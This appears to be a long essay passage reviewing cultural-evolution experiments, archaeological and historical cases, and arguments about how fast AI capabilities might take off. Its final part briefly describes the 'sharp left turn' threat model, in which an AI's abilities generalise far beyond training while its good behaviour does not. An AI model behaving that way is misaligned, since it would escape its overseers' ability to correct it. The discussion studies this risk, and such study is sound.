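François Osiurak and colleagues later ran a version in Lyon and concluded that understanding does help improve technology. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Again the wheels got faster, and scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed. But the quality of the written theories rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg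 and colleagues concluded that the prediction test was flawed because it asked students to compare pictures of wheels, when what they had practised was building them.

This criticism of the test is fair, but the evidence from the theories has a weakness too. Everyone in Gothenburg after the first generation inherited a theory, whereas students in the main Lille chains inherited only settings and speeds. The Gothenburg theories could therefore have improved as the wheels did, by copying and small changes.

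Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, avoided the problem of measuring understanding by including a task with nothing to understand. They recruited 900 people for two experiments. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the wheel's physics without showing it. For a third group, the computer assigned a payoff to each slider setting at random, so nobody could predict which untried setting would be good.

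Payoffs rose over the generations even in the random condition, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, where the maximum was 40 pence per try. People kept the settings that happened to pay well. Those whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned more throughout, by about 11 pence per try in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Part of the 11-pence advantage was luck, because people like symmetrical settings, which happened to do well in that experiment. Seeing the wheel made no detectable difference to payoffs.

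Blind search therefore works, but it slows down. If payoffs are random, the *n*th new setting has a 1 in *n* chance of beating all the earlier ones, which is 10 percent for the tenth setting and 1 percent for the hundredth. Understanding helps by directing people towards promising settings. In the second experiment, though, it helped mostly in the first three generations, after which people's ideas were no longer precise enough to help them find further improvements.

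Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. *Cultural evolution* (2021) describes research on the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, whose hunters have an incomplete causal understanding of their bows. But copying without understanding is a disadvantage when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example that a person whose usual materials run out may need to know why a technique worked to adapt it.

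### From an hour to thousands of generations

These experiments are good evidence that people keep improvements they can't fully explain, and that close contact can make a group settle on a solution too early. They are weaker evidence of how large each effect is, because that depends on payoffs and rules that the experimenters chose.

The participants also brought a lot of culture with them. They could read instructions, and most had probably folded a paper plane before. On their first try at the totem game, the 60 people playing alone produced only 20 of the 209 possible combinations, which suggests that they shared strong ideas about what might work. Such experiments can't show how accumulation began among ancestors who had little worth copying. They also can't show how much a slight improvement in copying would have helped, since every participant already had a modern human brain and a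 lifetime of practice at learning from others.

Compounding is harder still to study this way. The wheel had a top speed, and as Saral and colleagues point out, improving a design towards a fixed optimum differs from open-ended invention. The number of participants was also fixed, so the Montpellier students couldn't enlarge their group by designing a better net. The experiments therefore lacked the feedback between knowledge and population in the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, and we can't learn from them whether that feedback would have produced accelerating growth.

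The totem game does include one possible source of compounding, because each discovery can become an ingredient in others. With *n* items and up to four in a mixture, the number of possible mixtures is

(n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1) / 24 − 1.

This gives 209 mixtures for the six starting items, 1,000 for ten items and 10,625 for twenty. But most of these are useless, and a player has to search through them all. Knowledge speeds up invention only if the number of useful mixtures grows fast enough, or if people get better at guessing which ones they are. The game's programmers settled how fast the number grows by allowing 142 discoveries in total. For real technology, the only evidence is what people went on to invent and how quickly.

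## What archaeology and history show about gaining and losing knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich makes the best-known argument from outside the laboratory that accumulated knowledge matters more than individual intelligence. He cites European explorers who starved where local people lived well, a root crop that poisons people who prepare it carelessly, and Tasmania, which appears to have lost tools after the sea cut it off from mainland Australia.

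### Explorers who starved

In 1845, Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. Ice trapped them off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and Franklin and all 128 of his men died. Henrich stresses that most of them were young and healthy, and that they had the latest European equipment and about three years to learn how to live there. Inuit had lived in the area for generations and called a nearby bay Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat".

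The crew's intelligence clearly didn't make up for what they didn't know. But hunting that fed small, scattered Inuit camps might not have fed more than a hundred men in one place, however skilled they were. From 1903 to 1905, Roald Amundsen spent two winters at the same bay with a crew of six, and learned from the Inuit how to dress in furs and drive dogs. His success fits Henrich's argument, but he also had far fewer people to feed.

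In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek, in the country of the Yandruwandha people. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him until rescuers came. King benefited from their knowledge without having to learn much of it himself. We can't tell from a list of disasters how often stranded people do work out how to survive.

To show how much an Arctic hunter must know, Henrich lists the steps of an Inuit seal hunt and says that the hunter then has to cook the seal on a soapstone lamp. A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019) accused him of making this up, saying that Inuit ate their seal meat raw, and distrusted the whole book as a result. Inuit ate some meat raw and cooked some over lamps, and the anthropologist Franz Boas described their lamps and cooking pots in 1888, so Henrich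 didn't invent the cooking. He did exaggerate the need for it, since a starving sailor could have eaten the seal raw.

Another reader checked the studies behind Henrich's remarks on endurance running. Henrich gives the impression that human runners, unlike four-legged animals, don't tie their breathing to their strides. According to the studies, human runners usually do, but they can switch between several rhythms. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the argument about explorers.

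A reader named John Schilling raised the more important objection that passing on inventions is worth nothing if nobody can invent. The explorers' deaths show that clever people can't replace centuries of local knowledge in a few years, but not that the people who built up that knowledge were hardly cleverer than apes, and no chimpanzee could have learned seal hunting from the Inuit.

### A poison that people can't taste

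Bitter cassava (manioc) is a staple food in the Amazon, but its roots release cyanide. Amazonian cooks scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days. Henrich reports that few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the custom. Rinsing alone makes the root taste better, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm in the long run. Individual reasoning could make the recipe worse, because someone who skipped the later steps would save a lot of work and feel fine for years.

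In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told Patel how such a recipe might arise without anyone understanding it. A family that happens to process its cassava more thoroughly stays healthier and has more children, and the neighbours copy what successful families do. In Africa, he said, people adopted the crop without the full procedure and developed goitre and other signs of poisoning. Henrich thinks this process of copying successful families can also pick up small benefits, but that it might take a thousand years.

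Nobody watched the Amazonian recipe develop, so this history is a plausible reconstruction. The contrast with Africa is also less clear-cut than it sounds. A Slate Star Codex reader reported that a colleague from central east Africa said everyone there knows cassava can make you sick, and that people mostly keep it for famines. In some African poisoning outbreaks, the victims knew how to prepare cassava but cut the soaking short during a drought or war. Amazonian peoples have also eaten the root for thousands of years and may have evolved some tolerance to cyanide.

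Henrich has more direct evidence from Fiji, where taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain reef fish. He and his wife found that the forbidden species were the ones most likely to carry a toxin that harms fetuses and infants, and that none of the women knew this was the reason. How the taboos arose is as uncertain as in the case of cassava.

Clarke and Heyes (2016) review Henrich's book in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*. They find his general thesis reasonable but want him to specify which of four possible forms of cultural selection he means. With cassava, for example, people might prefer the better recipe, families that use it might have more children, or villages that use it might push out villages that don't. These processes would run at very different speeds.

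Clarke and Heyes also complain that Henrich never says exactly what the special human kind of learning is. His leading examples include a tendency to copy older or more successful individuals, which many other animals share. He treats such tendencies as genetic adaptations, but Clarke and Heyes think people may acquire much of their skill at learning from others through culture. They call such skills "cognitive gadgets". If they are right, culture produced part of the toddlers' lead over chimpanzees in copying, which makes premise 1 more believable.

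### What Tasmania lost

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Rising seas turned it into an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and by the 18th century about 4,000 people lived there. In Henrich's account, Tasmanians gradually lost bone tools, stone spear points, fishing and fitted clothing, and ended up with the simplest toolkit known among modern humans. He attributes these losses to having too few learners left to maintain difficult skills.

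Closer study has shortened the list of skills that Tasmanians are thought to have lost. Fay and colleagues summarise a review of the archaeological record which found that they gave up simple bone tools but made stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex. The popular claim that Tasmanians forgot how to make fire rests largely on the fact that early European visitors did not see them do it. The timing is also a problem, because bone tools and fish remains disappear from excavated sites roughly 3,500 to 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island was isolated. A slow decline would fit Henrich's model, but people would also have stopped making fishing gear if they had found better food than fish.

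The main critique of the population argument and the reply to it are each right about some tools. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether a shrinking population would lose tools at all. If people who catch 100 fish a day with nets lose some of their best net-makers and the catch falls to 90, they needn't switch to hand lines. They could practise more, store food or trade, and with fewer mouths to feed they might not need the other ten fish. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that many tools don't decline so gradually. If nobody can make a bowstring, bows are useless, and the skill of making arrows is soon lost too.

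The two sides also disagree about whom people learn from. The population effect requires some learners to seek out experts. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which people in small societies say they learned mainly from their parents, but Henrich and colleagues show that such interviews can mislead. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, say they learned most skills from a parent, yet young Aka men also learn from great elephant hunters. Robert Aunger compared the food taboos of parents and their grown children in the Congo Basin and found that many of the children had changed theirs. This evidence makes it reasonable to assume that people copied experts, but it doesn't show how common such copying was in ancient Tasmania.

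Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian record for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on this one example. That is fair to the theory, but Henrich designed it to explain the Tasmanian case.

Greenland provides better evidence that small groups can lose valuable skills. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* uses the Polar Inuit as a counterexample to Henrich, because they made complex implements with only a few hundred people. But after an epidemic in the 1820s, the Polar Inuit lost the kayak and the bow, and recovered both only when Inuit from Baffin Island joined them in the 1860s. They badly needed these tools, so a change of taste can't explain the loss. However, the cause was the sudden death of people who knew how to make them, whereas Henrich proposed a slow decline for Tasmania.

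### Counting tools

Anthropologists have compared many societies to test whether larger populations generally have better tools, since single cases can't settle the question. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) studied the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that each working part counted as one unit, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

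Larger populations had more types of fishing tool, but the effect was weak. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many types. At that rate, a population has to grow tenfold to double its range of tools. These returns diminish steeply rather than compound, as Henrich's model predicts when only the number of people increases.

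In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found the same link among 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard later co-wrote the critique by Vaesen and colleagues, so this result didn't come from a committed supporter of the idea.

Hunter-gatherers don't fit the pattern. *Tool use as adaptation* describes another study by Collard's team, which found that North American groups from the 16th to the 18th century had richer toolkits where the environment was riskier. A harpoon with many specialised parts is worth the effort of making if missing a seal means going hungry. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* reports that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools varies with a combination of risk and how often a group moves each year, not with population size. *Cultural complexity and complexity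 evolution* (2020) adds that Henrich's model works as claimed only if people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies counted the wrong people. They argue that the relevant measure is effective population size, which in genetics means the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of variation or random loss as the real one. For culture, this depends on how many people share information, and a band of fifty that trades and marries across a wide region may share it with thousands. Zonker, Padilla-Iglesias and Djurdjevac Conrad (2023), in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, simulated foragers in Central Africa over the past 120,000 years. Their simulated camps could keep an elaborate culture even when the population collapsed, by moving around and staying in touch.

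Such contact, like the rare visits in Ben-Oren and colleagues' model, makes the negative results weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Farmers tend to stay in one place, so the population of a farming group may be closer to the number of people its members learn from. This could be why the effect appears among farmers.

### Did growth speed up as numbers rose?

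If more people have more ideas, and ideas support more people, then population should have grown faster as it got larger. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 with estimates of world population going back a million years. In his model, everyone is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use every invention, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Until recently, food supply limited population, so better technology raised population rather than incomes. The percentage population growth rate should therefore be proportional to population, which is the rule of increasing returns that turns a small head start into an enormous one.

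Kremer found that population growth closely tracked population size over most of history, with the annual growth rate rising by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. The growth rates below are calculated from the population estimates he used.

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
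| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1200 | 265 | 0.15% |
| 1200–1400 | 360 | −0.01% |
| 1400–1700 | 350 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 | 0.49% |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 | 1.3% |

Population growth clearly accelerated after 1700, but the earlier pattern is irregular. Growth in the first millennium AD was only about a third as fast as in the millennium before, although the population was more than three times as large at the start. The population then fell slightly between 1200 and 1400, a period that included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Under Kremer's rule, a population of 50 million would grow by about 0.03 percent a year, but the estimates imply four times that rate. These errors hardly affect the statistical fit, because all the early growth rates are close to zero and the modern ones dominate. The rule has also failed since the 1960s, as growth has slowed while the population has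 kept rising.

The early figures are mostly guesswork. Those for the Stone Age come from multiplying land area by an assumed population density. For later periods, Kremer relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that many of the atlas's numbers are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Using such numbers to show that population and technology rose together is therefore partly circular.

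Kremer also compared places that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. Henrich likewise told Patel that almost every major invention appeared first in Eurasia, which had the most people and an east–west axis along which ideas could travel easily. The ranking fits the idea that larger populations develop more technology, but it covers only five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

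Archaeologists can look for acceleration without knowing how many people were alive. Colagè and d'Errico assessed 103 practices that emerged in the Stone Age for the kind of teaching each would have needed to survive. They concluded that people could explain things openly at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words together, and that a turning point towards modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. New practices and better teaching seem to have encouraged each other, which is a form of compounding. The study's main weakness is that it relies on modern archaeologists' judgments of how hard ancient skills were to learn. Older objects have also had more time to decay, although a separate check found that decay can't explain the sharp rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago.

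### Neanderthals and modern humans

Even if knowledge did compound, premise 4 holds only if it also produced power over rivals. Our species' closest rivals were the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals were much like us, with brains as large as ours or larger, extremely similar genomes, and probably something like modern speech.

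Henrich told Patel that the people who replaced the Neanderthals might have been individually worse at processing information, but that goes beyond the evidence. Neanderthals were heavily built, and larger bodies tend to go with larger brains. Dediu and Levinson list several brain-related genes that differ between the two groups, and nobody yet knows what most of these differences do.

The timing of modern humans' spread is a better reason to doubt that their brains explain it. Modern or nearly modern humans were in the Middle East just over 100,000 years ago, but they only began to spread across the Old World about 70,000 years ago and reached western Europe later still. Henrich suspects that the change came from institutions that linked distant groups, perhaps along with bows or other projectile weapons, but he admits that "we definitely don't know exactly what it was."

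Population size also mattered. Neanderthals lived in small groups, and Dediu and Levinson put their population at about a tenth of their successors'. A small population has a smaller collective brain, but it is also easier to crowd out or absorb, regardless of what it knows. If Neanderthals had merged into a population ten times as large, about 9 percent of the resulting DNA would have been theirs. In people outside Africa today, the figure is about 2 percent. Natural selection probably removed some Neanderthal DNA, but absorption alone is unlikely to explain their disappearance.

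The replacement was also slow. The two populations overlapped in Europe for about 5,000 years, though not always in the same regions. If one population grows just 0.1 percent a year faster than another, the ratio between them rises about 150-fold in that time. Slightly better clothing or a slightly safer food supply could therefore have been enough, without either population having anything close to decisive power when they met. Late Neanderthals in France may have copied blades and ornaments from the newcomers, although archaeologists disagree about who made these objects. If they did, the copying came too late or helped too little to prevent their replacement.

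### Expansions among equals

In later expansions, both sides were modern humans, so differences in their brains are unlikely to explain the outcome. Around 800 years ago, ancestors of today's Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland, across land where the Dorset people lived. According to Henrich, the newcomers had dog sleds, whaling boats, bows and arrows, and customs that kept distant camps in contact. The Dorset had no bows, although their ancestors had used them. Henrich thinks the Dorset had spread out, drifted into separate languages and lost technology as contact declined.

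The Dorset disappeared within perhaps a century or two, and ancient DNA shows almost no interbreeding with the Inuit. Henrich says the Inuit exterminated them, but there is little direct evidence of killing, and hunger or disease could also have killed off a small population that had lost its best hunting grounds. Tools and connections probably mattered more than numbers, at least at first, since there can't have been many early Inuit migrants.

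Farming made population size more important in the Bantu expansion. About 5,000 years ago, speakers of Bantu languages began to spread from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon, and they reached southern Africa some 3,000 years later. Their crops supported more people than foraging could, and they later added iron tools and cattle. Henrich describes the Bantu speakers as eliminating many hunter-gatherer populations, but they absorbed others. Foragers in the Congo Basin adopted Bantu languages, and Xhosa and Zulu speakers took click sounds from the foragers and herders they met.

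Henrich describes how, about 6,000 years ago, a group from northern Australia began to spread over seven-eighths of the continent without farming or metal. Its members had to marry outside their language group, and many communities gathered for months at a time to initiate young men, which gave them time to teach each other and exchange technology. This is the clearest case for the importance of institutions, but much of the evidence is linguistic, and people can adopt a new language without being displaced.

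The conquest of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, shows how quickly one group can destroy another of equal native ability. The Moriori of the Chathams and the Māori of New Zealand descended from the same Polynesian settlers and had been apart for only a few centuries. In 1835, about 900 Māori arrived with muskets, killed some 300 of about 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, only 101 Moriori were alive. The Māori prevailed partly because of their weapons and partly because the Moriori elders decided to keep an old law against killing.

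### When rivals copied

Among the Māori themselves, muskets gave a much shorter-lived advantage. The Ngāpuhi of the far north acquired large numbers of them first and raided far to the south in the 1820s. Other tribes then traded flax and food for guns, and by the late 1830s most had them and the wars had largely died down. The losers had suffered terribly, but no tribe ruled the rest.

People readily copy successful rivals, often without knowing which of their practices matter. According to a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “The Secret Of Our Success”* (2019), groups in the New Guinea highlands that raise more pigs gain allies, wives and migrants, and so have more fighters. In 1971, elders of one community there decided to adopt the pig-raising methods of a more successful neighbouring people, including singing to the pigs. Henrich and colleagues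 mention Netsilik Inuit hunters who made saws out of antler after seeing those of European explorers.

Rivals can copy an advantage only if they survive long enough and can get the materials. The Moriori had no time to copy, and the Dorset may have had too little contact with the Inuit to learn much. Foragers facing Bantu farmers had centuries, and some took up herding or farming, but growing crops meant giving up their way of life. Other apes had no chance to catch up, because even a chimpanzee that sees a hunter's gun can't make or trade for one.

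## What human evolution implies for AI takeoff: the arguments

People who expect a fast AI takeoff often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are the only animals known to have become able to build rockets, and by evolutionary standards they did so quickly. Critics mostly accept this but attribute it to culture, and argue that whatever made the change sudden has no counterpart in AI development.

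### A small change in the brain

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that if intelligence had become harder to improve as it rose, each step in human evolution should have taken far longer than the one before. He sees no such slowdown from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

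He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for the rest of the body. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to be worth the energy it used. That seems right, but it leaves open why extra thinking was useful. In the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, for example, bigger brains are useful because they can store more knowledge learned from others.

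Evolution improved brains from outside, whereas a capable enough AI could improve its own design and use each improvement to look for the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. The reactor's figure was only 1.0006, yet its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if an AI were almost good enough at improving itself, a marginal gain in that ability would be enough to keep it from stalling.

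Yudkowsky cites chimpanzees as evidence that a small change in a mind can have enormous effects. In an online debate about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he told Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual change, that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human impact. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time, so a few changes to an ape brain must have opened up many fields at once. The new brain evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but it was general enough to build nuclear power plants. If AI designs allow similar jumps, earlier systems with nearly all the same parts might give little warning of them.

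This argument depends on the leap having happened mainly inside individual brains. The 95 percent figure is a guess. People a hundred thousand years ago had brains about as large as ours but affected the world far less than we do.

Yudkowsky answers that the delay was short by evolutionary standards. He treats the last 10,000 years, in which humans progressed to building AI, as equivalent to about a month of AI development. The conversion roughly works if the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees correspond to the 70 or so years of AI research, which makes 10,000 years equivalent to about six weeks. But AI research is itself a product of culture and already moves at culture's pace, so a conversion based on the pace of genetic evolution seems hard to justify.

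### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would also transform the economy. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

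Humans look like a counterexample, because no slightly less intelligent species has a slightly smaller civilisation. Christiano responds with the changing selection pressures argument. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up knowledge. It doesn't favour a skill because the skill will matter in a thousand generations, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know even when the group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once being better at culture gave individuals a reproductive advantage, selection for it started, and progress looked sudden.

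AI developers, on the other hand, want their systems to be useful at every stage. If a simple change made AI much more useful, they would adopt it early, while the rest of the system was still weak, so usefulness would rise fairly steadily.

The start-up problem in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model somewhat supports this. Copying is of little use while nobody knows much, so natural selection could easily have failed to favor it in animals that would have benefited from it later.

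Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano has shown that AI development differs from evolution, but not that the difference makes progress smooth. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep moderately capable AI from doing much for the economy, so economic output would stay on trend until a far more powerful system arrived.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* compares the search for better designs to a walk through a landscape. Someone who always takes the steepest path is more likely to reach a cliff than someone who wanders, so selecting directly for an ability could make progress in it more abrupt. But developers may not select directly for general intelligence, because nobody has a good measure of it and they train AI on narrow tasks that they can score.

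A reader defended Christiano in the comments below that essay, arguing that if selection for intelligence began late, we can tell only that progress was then fast by evolutionary standards, and it may still have been gradual. The growth of the human brain over some two million years fits this reading. This reading also makes the argument more modest, because evolution is then very weak evidence about AI in either direction. Christiano says much the same in his own essay.

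Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. In their exchange, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent stage might last a month or an hour.

### Missing abilities and missed ideas

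Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agrees in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that apes have good general and social skills but lack advanced cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the main one.

| Why other apes lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Progress could jump once other abilities are in place |
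| The skills would be useful, but natural selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Christiano may be right |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Progress could jump once other abilities are in place |

Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's finding that a skill lasts much longer when people copy it slightly more accurately. Better memory or social understanding would reduce copying errors, so culture could go from nearly useless to very useful without any change in what natural selection favoured.

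Language shows why the second explanation might be true. A speaker needs a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies, so the first animal to talk would gain little. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives, so Ngo doubts that this obstacle was enough. He still gives this explanation the most weight because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of selective breeding.

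The third is the hardest to judge. Human infants learn language so easily that the ability looks like a complex adaptation, and this ability may have depended on earlier improvements in general thinking.

Ngo also questions whether developers would do better than evolution. He assigns only a 30 percent probability to the claim that they will continually pursue every simple, powerful change. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that anyone who had never seen culture would have failed to predict how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

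A late discovery could also have a larger effect than an early one. The longer developers overlook an idea that works better with more computing power, the bigger the jump when they try it. Developers also leave the details of a neural network to automatic training, which improves whatever they have chosen to measure. If they can't measure the ability they want, training may do little to improve it, much as natural selection did little to improve culture.

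A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that there must have been some simple way to improve an ape's capacity for culture, or humans would not have evolved. On this view, the important question is whether developers would fail to find the equivalent for AI.

Ngo himself mentions a good reason to expect smoother progress. People can fill in for an AI's missing abilities, so it can be useful long before it is good at every part of a job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. But abilities could still jump even if developers overlook nothing. They might know exactly what is missing, fail for years to solve it, and then see abilities rise sharply when they succeed.

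### Learning that dies with the learner

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the fast-takeoff view a new name in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He mentions the objection that human power came from the invention of culture, and that nothing within our existing culture can beat us in the same way, but he chooses not to argue the point.

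In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that what an animal learns over its life disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans began to pass on part of what they had learned, and Pope estimates how much difference this made.

Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genes get one. If only one brain update in 10,000 enters the shared culture, culture gains

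1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

updates per generation, so it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The inputs are guesses, and it is odd to count half a second of learning as equal to a round of natural selection across a whole population. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs are far off. If people passed on only one in 100 million of their updates, culture would still gain 12 updates per generation.

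That makes the estimate a poor explanation of what set humans apart. A young chimpanzee that learns termite fishing near its mother probably picks up more than one hundred-millionth of what she knows. By Pope's arithmetic, chimpanzee culture should also have far outpaced chimpanzee genetic evolution. But chimpanzee traditions level off early, so humans must have done more than pass on some of their learning.

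Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Evolution ran billions of learning steps in each brain for every change to the genes, then discarded the results. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, which they keep. They usually start each new model from scratch, but reusing the old ones would save little because each model takes much more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + …).

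None of this rules out a fast takeoff, and Pope names two other routes to one. AI systems could do AI research to speed up their own improvement, or they could collect their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. AI systems already do some research. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), they found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. His main point is that evidence about these routes has to come from AI, because early humans could not redesign their own brains.

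### Channels that animals already had

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit replies that animals never lost everything at death. Parents can influence their offspring through teaching, hormones in the womb, helpful microbes, chemical changes to genes, and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Because evolution produced so many ways to pass on more than genes, Kulveit thinks it would be surprising if a huge gain of this kind had gone unused.

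Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex, and he considers them a powerful means of imitation. This is his weakest evidence, because monkeys and apes are poor at copying actions.

One reader objected that none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is exactly the sort of invention that could bring a sudden change. It matters partly because it makes new kinds of message possible, not only because of how much information parents pass on.

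In Kulveit's alternative account, culture was a new search process. An idea, like a disease, spreads if each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. Ideas then vary and compete as genes do, but they do so faster and in many brains at once, and they can survive the death of any one person. Kulveit suggests that this search discovered fire, flexible communication, and specialisation with trade.

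He illustrates the difference between this and simply passing on more with an imaginary world in which human ancestors can cast a spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. Knowing the string raises their fitness by 50 percent. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and getting 127 of the bits right achieves nothing. These ancestors might have been able to teach each other a great deal without knowing the string, which was the only thing worth teaching. Their situation would change abruptly once somebody found it.

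The chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned skills they had failed to invent are a real but much milder case. They could learn the skills but needed a demonstrator who already knew them. But neither experiment showed a single discovery setting off continued growth, and there is no evidence that human culture began that way. Kulveit doesn't claim that it did. He argues that because nobody knows how human culture began, Pope can't be sure that a single discovery won't set off continued growth in AI.

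He also warns against inferring the cause from what modern humans are like. Chihuahuas are far tamer than wolves because of later breeding, not because their ancestors had some latent loyalty. Children may likewise learn so well from adults because thousands of generations of living with culture favoured those who did.

Kulveit thinks AI has more waste left to eliminate than Pope allows. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and then opened a new conversation, the model would have retained nothing. In that respect, deployed AI systems resemble Pope's animals, which lose what they learn.

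A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* estimates that if a model learned as efficiently as a person, training on 10 trillion tokens would be worth about 317,000 years of human experience, counting each token (a word or part of one) as one second. The commenter thinks such training would lead to an extremely fast takeoff, but doesn't expect models to reach human-like efficiency all at once.

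### Do language models already have culture?

Chimpanzees had neither the skills to learn from a rich culture nor a rich culture to learn from, and each lack helped to preserve the other. *Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that language models differ because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing from the start. The supply stays roughly the same until AI itself adds a great deal to human knowledge. Models are therefore under constant pressure to make better use of what they already have, and their abilities should rise steadily, without a sudden jump from gaining access to human culture.

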